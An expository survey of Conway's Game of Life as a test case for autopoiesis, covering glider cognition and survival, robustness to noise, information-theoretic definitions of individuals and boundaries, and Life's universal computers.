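Maturana and Varela use the term "cognitive domain" for the set of all interactions that an autopoietic system can survive. The interaction graph describes this domain for a glider. In their theory, a system can know something about its surroundings only by changing in response to them without falling apart. In this sense, a glider can know only the 93,788 arrangements that at least one of its two forms survives.

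The glider also can't distinguish between two arrangements in the same class, because both leave it in the same state. Beer compares the six classes to what the biologist Jakob von Uexküll called an animal's Umwelt, the world as it exists for that animal. The classes don't correspond to anything like food or predators. Every class except black and gray requires live cells in at least two separate places around the glider, as in the brown example.

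Beer grants that this use of "cognitive" is controversial and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral. His calculations don't depend on the word. They show that a glider's next state depends on both its present state and its surroundings, which is also true of many things that nobody would say have knowledge.

### The lives a glider can lead

Beer mapped the cognitive domain by imposing the surroundings one step at a time. On an actual board, the surroundings also follow the rule of Life, and they and the glider affect each other. Maturana and Varela call this mutual adjustment structural coupling. It rules out most of the histories that the interaction graph seems to allow. If the rest of the board is empty, only 4,458 of the 72,440 arrangements that a wedge survives for one step let it survive a second. It survives at least five steps in 2,362 of them and more than ten in 2,241.

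Beer also looked for communication between gliders, meaning interactions in which each changes the other's state and both survive. Two gliders on an otherwise empty board can't do this. When their edges overlap, either at least one disintegrates or both carry on unaffected, because a glider alone cannot put live cells in two separate places around its neighbour. With extra live cells nearby, Beer found a case in which both gliders changed state and one also changed course. They then travelled on together with their edges overlapping, but neither affected the other again.

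Larger surroundings are too numerous to test exhaustively. The next ring out has 32 cells, so the two rings together have 2⁵⁶ arrangements, about 72 quadrillion. Beer sampled some of these and found gliders that left a block behind and one that produced a second glider. To get a complete answer, he used very small boards in *Bittorio revisited*, where he could draw an interaction graph for the environment as well as for the glider. A possible life is a path on which the two graphs fit together at every step.

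Beer then located these lives in the graph of all the board's states. Each board has only one future, so a glider has many possible lives only in the sense that many starting boards contain a glider.

### One glider or several?

After 16 steps, a glider has moved four cells diagonally and occupies none of its original 22 cells. On Maturana and Varela's view, it can still be the same glider, since living cells also replace their matter. But having the same organization can't be enough, because then all the gliders from one gun would be a single individual. Beer therefore counts a glider as the same one from one step to the next if the later glider lies entirely within the earlier one's light cone, the area the earlier one could have influenced by then.

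The reversed glider in the brown example meets this criterion, but is a doubtful case. Its lower right live cell came to life because it had three live neighbours, two of which were strays. The criterion depends on where the new glider is, not on how much of it the old one produced. One could equally well say that the old glider and the strays destroyed each other and left a new glider behind. Beer says something similar about the devices that enthusiasts have built to turn gliders. In every case he had examined, the device destroys the glider and creates another several steps later.

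A related problem is how to treat an entity that breaks and then recovers. The eater in the previous section, for example, loses its corner at step 4 and regains it at step 5. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) points out that, by Beer's definition, an entity loses its identity when its closed network breaks, even if the network then recovers. An eater would therefore die each time it ate, and a new one would take its place. Beer proposed relaxing the definition either by requiring only the potential for closure or by accepting the persistence of any closed organization. The second option seems too permissive, since a glider that collapsed into a block might then count as having survived.

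Beer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice depends partly on the observer, and that a different choice would change the survival limits they derive for the glider. The number of configurations is also a choice. Nothing inside a glider registers its orientation, so arguably it has only two states from the inside, wedge and rocket, and the six classes reduce to four.

Riegl and Thill (2024), in *Autopoiesis meets mechanistic computation*, wrote a program to act as the observer, and in doing so found out how many such choices there are. They ran it on 35 steps of an AND gate built from a glider gun and an eater. The program grouped adjacent live cells with dead cells around them, linked the changes from step to step into a network, and searched for parts of the network that repeat. It identified the gliders, the eater and the gun as autopoietic. Riegl and Thill had to decide how close together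 in time two states must be for the program to compare them. They also had it search for short cycles first, so that it would identify a glider separately from the gun that fired it.

A glider crossing an empty board survives by all of these standards, so such choices make little difference there. They matter in collisions, where we most want to know whether an individual has survived.

### Is surviving enough for cognition?

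The philosopher and cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that autopoiesis is not enough for the kind of meaning that cognition involves. The concept covers only whether a system survives or disintegrates, so nothing could be better or worse for a system that survives either way. He proposes adding adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself to stay away from the limits of its survival.

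Beer replies that a glider already does more than survive or disintegrate. A disturbance it survives can change its state, and its state affects what it can survive next. A glider in the wedge state survives 72,440 arrangements, while one in the rocket state survives only 22,496 and would be destroyed by any blue arrangement. A system that persists therefore behaves as if its past were changing its future responses, and Beer sees no need for a separate regulating mechanism.

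This shows that a glider's history matters, but regulation in Di Paolo's sense would also have to steer the glider away from danger, and the six classes show no such tendency. A blue disturbance keeps the glider in its sturdier form, but brown and orange ones turn it into a rocket, as an ordinary step would, and a green one leaves it a rocket when it would otherwise have become a wedge. Beer and colleagues add that the limits of a glider's survival depend partly on cells in the second ring out, which it cannot sense. They connect this with earlier work on a model cell, which suggested that a system can be adaptive without explicitly sensing its limits. That may be true of the model cell, but a glider doesn't seem to avoid its limits at all.

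Gaul thinks part of the dispute is about terminology. He doesn't object to others reserving "cognition" for systems with goals or norms, as long as they accept that even the simplest autopoietic system responds to its surroundings in ways that its own organization determines.

We may be able to learn something about cognition from a glider even if it isn't cognitive. The philosopher Patrick McGivern posed a dilemma about simple non-living systems such as self-propelled oil droplets, and it applies equally to gliders: either they are cognitive, or they are no use as minimal models of cognition. The dilemma relies on an influential account in which a minimal model explains a phenomenon only because it is itself an instance of it. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* rejects the dilemma because that account was designed for phenomena in physics such as fluid flow, and cognitive behaviours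 don't form a class of that kind. It instead defends Beer's approach to modelling. If a simple system does something that people thought required internal representations, then the behaviour doesn't require them, whether or not the system is cognitive.

The same paper treats behaviour as cognitive when a system's sensing guides its movement in a way that serves its needs. A feather in the wind moves, but the movement does nothing to maintain it. A glider is a less clear case, because it moves by rebuilding itself. But when a collision changes its direction, the change does not serve its survival.

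Beer's stated aims are modest. In a seminar abstract on World Wide, a site that lists scientific talks, he says that such toy models help to teach the concepts of autopoiesis, expose their strengths and weaknesses, and make the theory more mathematical. The glider has served these purposes well, because most of the difficulties described above were found only when someone had to specify exactly which cells and processes belong to it. Biologists have begun to take an interest too. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* proposes using toy models like the glider to start thinking about limits of survival that arise from a cell's own workings, rather than limits a modeller imposes.

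### Larger neighbourhoods and continuous space

In *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata* (2024), Gaul tested whether Beer's account works outside Life. Gaul began with Larger than Life, a family of automata in which a cell's neighbourhood can extend further than one cell. A dead cell becomes live, or a live cell survives, if the share of live cells in its neighbourhood falls within a certain range. In Life, which belongs to this family, neighbourhoods extend one cell in each direction. Under Bosco's rule, another member, they extend five cells in each direction and contain 121 cells, and a six-by-six square is a still life.

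The four kinds of process carry over, but brute force doesn't, because the square's boundary is five cells wide and the ring of outside cells that can affect it at the next step contains 420 cells, compared with 24 for a glider. Gaul therefore worked with the density of live cells. A dead cell becomes live when its neighbourhood contains between 34 and 45 live cells, so the square stays exactly as it is if no cell in its boundary has a count in that range. The square can also recover in one step from having two live cells in its boundary. Gaul suggests that the damaged square might count as another form of the same individual, like the glider's wedge and rocket, but admits that the choice of how long to allow for recovery is partly arbitrary.

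Gaul then turned to RealLife, in which space is continuous but time still advances in steps. A single point has no area, so changing it affects nothing else, and processes have to involve whole regions. The mathematician Marcus Pivato had proved that RealLife has square still lifes. As of 2024, nobody had proved that it has oscillators or moving patterns like gliders, and Gaul could not yet say how to define a network of processes in continuous space.

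His thesis a year later offers a definition that treats the network as the limit of larger and larger graphs. As evidence, he calculated one measure of how the processes in a square still life are linked, and found that it approaches the RealLife value as the neighbourhood grows. He also showed how to work backwards from an individual's organization to rules under which it could exist. Lenia, in which time is also continuous, remains harder. Gaul wrote in 2024 that the mathematics for analysing its creatures in this way would have to be invented.

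## How easily are gliders and other patterns destroyed?

A glider crosses an empty board unharmed, but a few live cells nearby are often enough to destroy it. To work out how often this happens, Beer and colleagues used the glider's process network to derive its viability constraint, which separates the conditions the glider survives from those it doesn't.

### One step in random surroundings

The calculation covers 78 cells: the glider's own 22, the 24 around them, and a second ring of 32. The second ring matters because a glider moves into part of the first ring, and the next states of those cells depend on neighbours in the second. About one in two million of the 2⁷⁸ possible configurations has a glider at its centre.

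Beer and colleagues divide the configurations that contain a glider into two groups. In 183,360,743,800,832 of them, the viability interior, there is still a glider one step later. In the other 143,876,619,822,432,256, the viability boundary, there isn't. The share that survives is

183,360,743,800,832 / (183,360,743,800,832 + 143,876,619,822,432,256) ≈ 0.00127,

which is about 0.13%, or 1 in 786. "Boundary" is an odd name for the other 99.87%, but every configuration in it is one step away from having no glider.

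Beer's 2014 counts imply better odds, with a glider surviving 1 in 353 arrangements of the first ring, averaged over the wedge and the rocket. Those counts appear to assume that the second ring is empty. If it isn't, three live cells in a row just ahead of the first ring can bring a cell to life in the new glider's margin of dead cells. Under the stricter definition, the new glider then no longer exists, even if its five live cells are all in the right places.

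Beer and colleagues mention a looser standard, under which a glider that broke up and immediately re-formed would count as a survivor. This standard would move some configurations from the boundary to the interior and raise the survival rate.

The figure also gives every arrangement of the 56 outside cells equal weight, which means that on average half of them are live. In ash, only about 3% of cells are. If each outside cell were live with a probability of 3%, all 56 would be dead 18% of the time, and the glider would then be certain to survive the step. In real ash they are all dead more often than that, because the live cells are clumped together with wide gaps between the clumps. The figure of 1 in 786 therefore describes a glider placed in a fresh soup, whereas a glider crossing ash is safe for most of its journey, until it runs into a clump.

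### What one changed cell does

Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025), in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, studied the smallest possible disturbance, a single cell flipping from live to dead or back. In their version of Life, any cell can flip spontaneously, but flips are so rare that the board settles before the next one. A flip can affect a pattern only if it happens within two cells of a live cell, since a stray live cell further away dies.

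A block has 36 such positions, counting its own cells. Flips in eight of them do no lasting harm, 16 erase the block, eight turn it into a beehive, and four turn it into a boat. The block repairs any single deletion, but it is much worse at coping with an extra cell. Here a stray live cell appears directly above the block's left column:

```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
. # .    . # #    . # .    . . .    . . .
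. # #    # . .    # . .    # # .    . . .
. # #    . # #    . # .    . . .    . . .
```

In the first step, the top two cells of the block die because each has four live neighbours. The two bottom cells and the stray survive, and two new cells appear, but after four steps no live cells are left.

A blinker has 35 positions where a flip might matter. Flips at ten of them do no lasting harm, flips at 11 erase the blinker, and flips at another ten turn it into a beehive. The other four positions are directly above and below the centre of a horizontal blinker. Adding a cell at any of these produces a group of four blinkers, with 12 live cells instead of three. A glider has 46 positions where a flip might matter, and on average a flip at 32 of them leaves no glider. The odds that a glider remains are far better than 1 in 786, because only one cell has changed and the rest of the board is empty.

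Vidunas and Vaicekauskas also looked for "immortal" patterns, which belong to a set whose members only ever turn into one another when a cell flips. They searched small boards whose opposite edges are joined, from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10, following every pattern that repeated flips can produce from a block. On the largest board they found 513,875 patterns, and none except the empty board was immortal. Most were also very rare, and until the 10 × 10 board goes empty, it spends about 96% of its time in just ten patterns. Noise of this kind favours small, common objects over elaborate ones. Whether an immortal pattern exists on an infinite board remains open.

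### Why some patterns recover

In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) tested many patterns by adding or killing one or two live cells. They compared the result with the original in three ways. Equality requires the two to be identical, inclusion tests whether the result is larger, and cosine similarity measures how much the two overlap. For example, when a stray cell turns a block into a boat, the boat keeps three of the block's four cells and has five in all, so the cosine similarity is 3/√(4 × 5), or about 0.67.

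Resilience was rare by these measures, and most disturbed patterns settled within two steps. A still life that ranked high on one measure rarely ranked high on the others, and in *Resilient Life* no still life was the most resilient to more than one type of disturbance. The block, for example, recovers from the deletion of any one cell, but only four of the 32 possible additions leave it unharmed. Patterns with about half their cells live seemed more resilient, while symmetry didn't help.

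The eater loses a corner to every glider it absorbs, and regains it only with the glider's help. The corner needs three live neighbours to come back to life, but the eater supplies only two. The third is a leftover piece of the glider. If someone deletes the same corner when no glider is near, the eater collapses, and six steps later the board is empty.

Enthusiasts call a pattern a catalyst if it changes the course of a nearby reaction and then returns to its original shape. Eaters are catalysts, and a block can be one if the reaction removes only one of its cells. Catalysts recover because someone has matched them to a particular reaction, whose debris either helps to repair them or stays out of the way. They also need time to recover. For example, a reflector that Karel Suhajda found in 2012, which turns gliders onto a new path, needs at least 52 steps between gliders. So even if a pattern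 recovers from an expected collision, we know little about how it will cope with an unexpected one.

### Noise in a logic circuit

Larger devices have more places where something can go wrong. Kroc (2022), in *Robust massive parallel information processing environments in biology and medicine*, used glider guns to simulate an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. A glider stands for 1 and its absence for 0. Such circuits rely on gliders being fragile, because colliding streams can cancel each other out. According to the online guide *Conway's Game of Life*, many two-glider collisions leave nothing behind, and only a few make a mess.

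Kroc then let each cell flip with a probability of 0.0001 per step. The gun and its gliders soon broke up. Higher error rates destroyed the circuit sooner, and it failed at every rate he tried. He notes that a structure's risk of being hit by an error grows roughly with the square of its width.

Gosper's gun fits into a rectangle of 36 by 9 cells. At Kroc's lowest error rate, one of those 324 cells flips about every 31 steps, or roughly once for every glider the gun fires. A flip in any of 32 positions destroys a glider, so at the same rate a glider should last about 310 steps on average, long enough to move 78 cells diagonally.

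Physicists study how errors spread by running two copies of a system that start out slightly different. *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States* describes the damage as healing if the number of cells that differ between the copies falls to zero, and as spreading otherwise. In simulations of a Life board under a stream of gliders, damage grew roughly with the square of time for about ten steps, then almost in proportion to time. The area that flipping a cell could affect grows with the square of time, so after those first steps the damage covers a shrinking share of that area.

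Timing errors can also break a pattern. *Does Life resist desynchronisation?* describes experiments by Blok and Bergersen in which each cell updates with probability α at each step. The board's overall behaviour undergoes a phase transition as α varies. Since four of a glider's cells must change at every step, it completes a normal step with probability α⁴. Even if α is 0.99, it has only about a 2% chance of completing 100 normal steps in a row.

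In *Thermodynamics in Stochastic Conway Game of Life* (2023), populations died out sooner as the flip probability rose from 0 to 2%, but above 18% the noise kept creating new live cells, so populations practically never died out. A population's survival under heavy noise is therefore not evidence that any pattern in it survives.

### Can Life machinery tolerate faults?

Most known ways of tolerating errors involve changing the rule. Kroc's own variant has ten cell states and sustains oscillating structures at an error rate of 1%. But this test is easier than the one he gave the AND gate, because errors in his published algorithm affect only cells that would otherwise have been set to zero. *Practical Fault Tolerant 2D Cellular Automata* (2015) proposes replacing an automaton's cells with redundant groups and adding rules that correct errors.

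*Computation with competing patterns in Life-like automaton* (2011) uses a related two-state rule in which some still lifes withstand any outside disturbance. The smallest of these is six cells square. They can serve as walls that guide signals through a circuit. A live cell survives with up to five live neighbours under that rule but dies with four or more in Life, which probably explains part of the difference in robustness.

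In *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, Gacs constructed a one-dimensional automaton that can reliably carry out arbitrarily large computations even though every cell has a constant probability of error at each step. Cellular automata therefore don't have to be fragile. But Gacs's automaton is extremely complicated, and his result doesn't show how to build reliable machinery under Life's rule.

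Enthusiasts have suggested surrounding a machine in Life with a wall that collapses predictably when a glider hits it. The collapse would trigger construction machinery inside to rebuild the wall. This might protect against any single glider, but repairs could be so slow that the wall would still be down when a second glider arrived a million steps later. The design would also not protect against other kinds of debris.

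The difficulty grows quickly with the number of parts. If a machine needs all of its *n* parts, and each independently survives a given period with probability *q*, the whole machine survives with probability *qⁿ*. A machine with 1,000 parts that are each 99.9% reliable survives with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of survival, each part could fail only about once in 100,000 periods.

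The single-cell results imply that a thousand well-spaced blocks have 28,000 positions where a flip does lasting damage. For an even chance that all of the blocks last a million steps, the flip probability per cell per step would have to be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The lowest rate in Kroc's experiment was four million times higher. Ordinary Life has no random flips, but stray gliders and debris can do the same damage.

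Spare copies help if they are far enough apart. If one machine has a 37% chance of surviving, at least one of ten independent copies survives about 99% of the time. Copies close together aren't independent, because a machine that breaks up can throw out gliders and debris that destroy its neighbours. One proposed machine therefore clears the space around it, builds copies of itself there, and leaves barriers of ash between them. If each machine has a 37% chance of lasting long enough to reproduce, those that do must each build at least three copies, or the population will shrink.

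## How can the boundary of an entity be found in the cells?

Beer's glider boundary, Krakovna and Kumar's mask, and Steinhart's definition of a glider all start from a pattern that somebody has already recognized. Steinhart defines a glider as a chain of live-cell arrangements, in which the rule of Life turns each into the next and the shapes repeat in a cycle. The cells must be live because a region with the glider's shape could contain dead cells, and five live cells at a single step aren't enough because a glider lasts. This definition helps only if we know which shapes to look for. Working out which cells belong together as one thing is harder when we have only the history of a board and no list of known patterns.

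A glider moves across the board, so it isn't a fixed set of cells. Most methods for finding entities also use probabilities, but Life's rule is deterministic, so the starting board determines every later state. To get probabilities, we have to choose a distribution over starting boards, for instance by making each cell alive with probability one half.

### Screening off the inside

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two others statistically. If *V* is the inside of a system, *E* is its environment and *B* is the boundary, then *B* is a Markov blanket when

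*P*(*V*, *E* | *B*) = *P*(*V* | *B*) × *P*(*E* | *B*).

In other words, if we know the state of the boundary, learning about the environment tells us nothing more about the inside.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses this idea in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* to define the boundary of a living system. He divides the boundary into an active part *A*, which the inside mostly controls, and a passive part *P*, which the environment mostly controls. He then measures how much information leaks across in each direction:

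infiltration = *I*(*V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*)

exfiltration = *I*(*P*′, *E*′ ; *V* | *A*, *P*, *E*)

A prime marks the state at the next step. *I*(*X* ; *Y* | *Z*) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that *Y* adds about *X* for someone who already knows *Z*. Critch combines these quantities over time, for example by averaging, and both are zero for a perfect boundary. He also requires the inside and the boundary to carry out a decision-making process that maintains the whole arrangement.

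On a Life board, perfect boundaries are everywhere. We can draw a square frame two cells thick around any region, and call its inner layer *A* and its outer layer *P*:

```
E E E E E E E
E P P P P P E
E P A A A P E
E P A V A P E
E P A A A P E
E P P P P P E
E E E E E E E
```

The cells in *V* and *A* have neighbours only in *V*, *A* and *P*, so their next states depend only on those three regions and infiltration is zero. The cells in *P* and *E* have neighbours only in *A*, *P* and *E*, so exfiltration is zero too. This is true for every starting distribution, whether the frame contains a block, part of a gun or nothing. The requirement about decisions doesn't clearly exclude an empty square either, because Critch leaves the form of the decision rule open and the rule of Life predicts the next states of *V* and *A* perfectly.

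A glider flies through the frame. Critch's variables don't have to be regions of space, so we could try letting *V* be the state of the glider, wherever it is. Biehl, in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, explains why this fails. Suppose two gliders are on the same path, and the front one already has the position and state that the rear one will have in 17 steps. To follow the rear glider for those 17 steps, a function would have to detect a glider in either position. On this board it would detect two gliders in different states, so it couldn't return a single state.

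The division between glider and environment would also have to appear and disappear with the glider. Biehl sees promise in mathematics for systems whose connections change over time, but it would have to be extended to systems that appear, grow, replicate or vanish.

Markov blankets also depend on the probability distribution the modeller chooses. If the starting cells are independent, any set of them is a Markov blanket between any two other sets at step 0. If the board contains only one glider in a known position, nothing is uncertain, so every division of the board passes the test.

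### Patterns whose parts predict one another

Another approach gives every cell a score at every step. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, measured how much a neighbour's state helps predict a cell's next state when the cell's own past is already known. Gliders stood out, which supported the old conjecture that they are among the main carriers of information in cellular automata. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) found that a different measure was higher at blinkers, gliders and collisions in one-dimensional automata.

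These filters highlight cells but don't group them into things. If two gliders collide and one glider comes out, a filter doesn't reveal whether it is one of the original two. Martin Biehl makes this objection in his thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*. With Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani, he developed a measure that applies to a whole pattern in space and time, meaning a choice of cells and steps together with the state of each cell at each of those steps. If we divide a pattern *x* into parts *x*₁ to *xₖ*, its integration is

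log₂ [ *p*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*₁) × … × *p*(*xₖ*)) ].

The pattern is an entity if this number is positive for every way of dividing it. Roughly, each part must make the rest more likely. In a deterministic automaton with equally likely starting boards, *p*(*x*) is the share of starting boards that produce *x*, so we can calculate it by counting boards.

One of Biehl's test cases has two cells, which never change and are each equally likely to be live or dead. The pattern "cell 1 is live at steps 0 and 1" has a probability of 1/2, while the product of its two parts' probabilities is 1/4. The ratio is 2, so its integration is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The pattern "cells 1 and 2 are both live at step 0" has a probability of 1/4, the same as the product, so its integration is zero. The measure therefore joins a cell to its own past but not to the other cell. It also produces overlapping entities. For example,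 "cell 1 is live at steps 0 and 2" also has an integration of 1 bit, although it skips step 1.

This definition suits a glider better than a Markov blanket does, because a pattern can occupy different cells at each step and can occur in some histories but not others. In a soup with independent cells, a glider at step 0 scores zero by itself, so it can be an entity only over more than one step. But Biehl calculated the measure only for tiny systems, never for a glider. Even for a single step, there are about 4.5 quadrillion ways to divide a glider's 22 cells into parts.

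### Predicting one's own future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, treat an individual as something that carries information from its past into its future. For a system *S* and its environment *E*, they define

autonomy: *A*\* = *I*(*S*′ ; *S*)

non-closure: *nC* = *I*(*S*′ ; *E* | *S*).

Autonomy, *A*\*, is the number of bits that the system's present state provides about its next state. Non-closure is the number of bits that the environment adds. A second measure of autonomy, *A* = *I*(*S*′ ; *S* | *E*), counts only the bits that the system adds when the environment is already known. The 2020 version, *The information theory of individuality*, uses *A*\* to measure "organismal" individuality and *A* to measure "colonial" individuality, which is found in microbes that rely on constant interaction with their surroundings.

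To find an individual's boundary, Krakauer and colleagues start with a few variables and keep adding more until autonomy stops rising.

Suppose a board contains only a glider, which is equally likely to be in any of the four states of its cycle. If *S* is the glider's state, then *A*\* is 2 bits, its maximum, and *nC* is zero. By this measure a glider is a perfect individual, but we can use its state as a variable only if we have already found the glider. If *S* is instead a fixed set of cells, the glider soon leaves it. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained how to choose the best variables.

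The stopping rule also causes trouble in Life. Autonomy can never fall as a system grows, and it can rise when we add something unrelated. For example, if two distant places on a board each have an even chance of containing a block, one place has an autonomy of 1 bit and both together have 2 bits. Non-closure is zero in both cases, so the procedure would keep adding blocks until it had combined all of them into one individual.

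Searching every possible boundary would be very slow. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide *n* variables into a system and an environment, which gives about 3 × 10²³ divisions for the 78 cells in Beer and colleagues' survival calculation. The approach is better suited to a small, fixed set of variables. For example, *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies it to simulated ecosystems in which each variable is the population of one species.

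### Gliders as the reason for a coincidence

ARC's imaginary scientists want to know why two distant sensors detect live cells exactly 100 steps apart more often than expected by chance. Suppose their model of the readings fills a grid at random with 10% of cells live, then runs Life for 1,000 steps. The aim is to find an argument, based on how the model works, that explains why the coincidence is common.

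The simplest argument treats all cells as independent. The share of live cells then falls from 10% to about 5% after one step and to less than 1% after two. If cells were independent, the two sensors would be unrelated, so this argument can't explain the coincidence.

A better argument adds that a glider's five live cells will appear at a given place about 0.004% of the time. The cells ahead of the glider will probably be empty, in which case it will set off both sensors. Both sensors should therefore go off together about 0.004% of the time, compared with 0.0001% by chance and the 0.01% that the scientists observe. The estimate is rough, since it is four times 0.1⁵, which seems to allow for four arrangements of five live cells but ignore the dead cells around them. If we also require Beer's 17 dead cells, the rate falls to about 0.0007%, which is still well above chance.

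The argument also provides a test for gliders. A pair of readings is due to a glider if those five cells appeared and nothing got in the way. Two separate gliders that each set off one sensor don't count, and neither does a glider that hits debris and is replaced by a new one nearby. A glider that starts to fall apart and happens to be restored by a second piece of debris probably doesn't count either, unless such accidents were common in the model's training data. Beer would decide such a case by what happened to that glider, whereas the answer from this test depends partly on how often similar things happen to other gliders.

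The test also rejects gliders from a gun, because the argument assumes gliders form by chance at the start. ARC hoped to solve this by looking for the latest common cause of both readings, which would be the glider in flight rather than whatever produced it. ARC wasn't sure this would work, and its account of such arguments was too informal to check.

ARC first hoped that the simplest explanation of the training data would pick out gliders. By the time of the post, it had turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags a new case if some explanation covers nearly all of the training data but not that case. This can flag a fake glider, but may also flag a real one with an unusual origin. ARC thought such a detector could be useful but would not solve the original problem.

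### Choosing the variables

Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets treats the choice of variables as part of the problem. It starts from the set of all possible boards. A variable is any way of sorting those boards into groups, for instance by whether a certain cell is live at step 10 or whether the top left corner contains a glider. A factorization is a set of basic variables, called factors, such that every combination of their values corresponds to exactly one board. In Life, the starting cells are the obvious factors because they determine everything that happens later.

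The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. On a Life board, a cell's history lies within the square of starting cells close enough to influence it. If the histories fill these squares, a cell at step 3 comes before a cell at step 5 exactly when the two are at most two rows and two columns apart, which is when a signal at the speed of light could travel from one to the other. We can therefore recover an order in time from the histories, without using the step numbers.

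But the order depends on which factors we choose. Take two starting cells, *a* and *b*. We could replace the factor *b* with the variable "*a* and *b* are in the same state", since the new pair of factors still determines both cells. The history of *b* would then contain both factors and the history of *a* only one, so *a* would come before *b*, even though both are at step 0.

Statistics can sometimes rule out a factorization, because the factors should be independent. If each cell is live with probability one third, *a* and the new variable are not independent, but at one half they are, and both factorizations fit equally well. The usual soup, in which half the cells are live, is therefore a poor choice for discovering from statistics alone that the cells are the basic variables.

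Factored sets allow a boundary to be a feature of the whole board, as seems necessary for a glider, instead of a list of cells. But they don't identify which of the enormous number of features is a boundary.

### Changing cells to see what follows

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proves that no measure of information can identify individuals from the record of a run alone. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions and proved the results under Doubrovinski's direction.

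The proof compares two automata in which every cell has two components. In the first automaton, nothing ever changes. In the other, each cell's second component moves one cell to the right at each step. If the second components all start at zero, both automata produce the same motionless history, which contains two copies of one pattern. But if we changed the left copy, the change could reach the right copy only in the second automaton. To learn whether the copies are separate, we therefore need to know what would happen if we altered the cells.

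Doubrovinski therefore imagines replacing a region's contents with every possible arrangement. The region "transmits" to a later one if a short program can locate the later region and if, for at least three quarters of the replacements, we could work out almost exactly which arrangement we put in from the later region's contents. A lineage is a series of regions that transmit to one another and whose contents change by only a few bits per step. Lineages belong to the same individual if changes can pass between them.

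Merging and splitting entities cause trouble for most of the other methods, but this one represents them as joins and forks in a family tree. Doubrovinski proves that, under the parity rule, a square region with sides of *q* cells splits into four separate individuals by step *q*. In this rule, a cell becomes live if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are live.

The paper doesn't test a glider in Life, but a glider would probably fail the definition. There are about 4.2 million ways to fill its 22 cells, and few of them are gliders. In most cases nothing would travel along the glider's path, so a few dozen steps later the place where the glider should be would be empty, and we couldn't tell from it which arrangement we had put in. Repair counts against a pattern for the same reason, since a block that regrows a deleted cell erases the evidence of which cell was missing. The definition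 favors patterns that preserve changes to themselves, but most lasting patterns in Life either undo such changes or are destroyed by them.

Under the parity rule, all regions of the same shape behave the same way, so the method finds descendants everywhere and no region stands out. To pick out preferred individuals, Doubrovinski adds an autonomy condition, which requires that changes just outside a region have little effect on its descendant. This condition would single out particular regions only if the rule supported membranes that are made of cell states and repair themselves after most changes. Nobody has yet constructed a rule in which such membranes provably mark out the individuals.

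## What does it settle that Life can compute anything computable?

Whoever builds a computer on a Life board knows where its parts are, so finding them doesn't require a theory of boundaries. According to LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, Conway wanted from the start to prove that a simple rule could support a universal computer, a machine that can run any program given enough time and memory. He succeeded, so if an intelligent program is possible, some Life board runs it. Flint's suggestion of building an AI out of cells relies on this. But a program can run without affecting the cells around its machine.

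### Logic from colliding gliders

As in Kroc's AND gate, the gliders in a stream stand for 1s and the gaps for 0s. Logic comes from collisions in which two gliders meet at right angles and destroy each other. Rendell (2014), in *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life*, describes the gates that Conway used in his proof. Suppose a gun's stream crosses input A and then input B, timed so that the gliders meet:

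```
input A                1 1 0 0
input B                1 0 1 0
gun                    1 1 1 1
gun after crossing A   0 0 1 1    NOT A
B after crossing gun   1 0 0 0    A AND B
gun after crossing B   0 0 0 1    neither A nor B
```

The gun's gliders get past A only where A has a gap. B's gliders then get through only where a glider in A had removed the gun's glider. Inverting the last row gives A OR B. Streams with a glider every 30 steps can't cross without colliding, so Conway thinned them to one every 60 steps where they had to cross.

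Gates provide only a fixed amount of memory. For unlimited memory, Conway stored a number as the distance of a block from its base. In a version that Dean Hickerson built in 1990, two gliders pull the block one cell closer along a diagonal, and three push it one cell farther away.

Such counters can replace the tape of a Turing machine. If the tape has only the symbols 0 and 1, the symbols on each side of the read/write head form a binary number, with the last digit next to the head. Suppose that, read toward the head, the left side is 101, or 5, and the right side is 110, or 6. To write a 1 and move right, the machine doubles 5 and adds 1 to get 11, and halves 6 to get 3. The remainder, 0, is the next symbol it reads.

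### Rendell's Turing machine

A universal computer made of counters is hard to follow, because one has to encode the input as large numbers and decode the output. Paul Rendell therefore built a Turing machine directly in 2000. At each step, a Turing machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a table. The entry specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and what state to enter. Rendell's first machine had three states and three symbols, and it doubled a string of 1s:

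| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | write 0, left, S2 | write 2, left, S1 | write 2, right, S0 |
| S1 | write 2, right, S0 | never happens | write 2, left, S1 |
| S2 | write 0, left, halt | never happens | write 1, left, S2 |

The machine starts in S0 on the leftmost 1. It changes each 1 to a 2, each time adding another 2 at the left end of the string. When no 1s remain, it turns all the 2s into 1s. The machine takes 16 steps to turn two 1s into four, and each of its steps takes many steps of Life.

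Rendell's *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes how the table is built on the board. It is a grid of nine memory cells, each a loop of circulating gliders. To look up an entry, the machine sends one spaceship along the row for the current state and another along the column for the symbol. They collide at the right cell and form a block. A nearby oscillator turns the block into a glider, which opens a gate and lets the data out.

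The tape is two stacks that meet at the head. Each stack cell traps up to three gliders, which bounce between two glider streams. A gap in a stream lets them out. Moving the head takes a symbol off one stack and puts one on the other.

In 2010 Rendell completed a universal version with 13 states and eight symbols, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates that machine. Its tape was still finite, so he later added two convoys of moving patterns. They fire gliders that add new cells to the ends of the stacks faster than the machine can use them.

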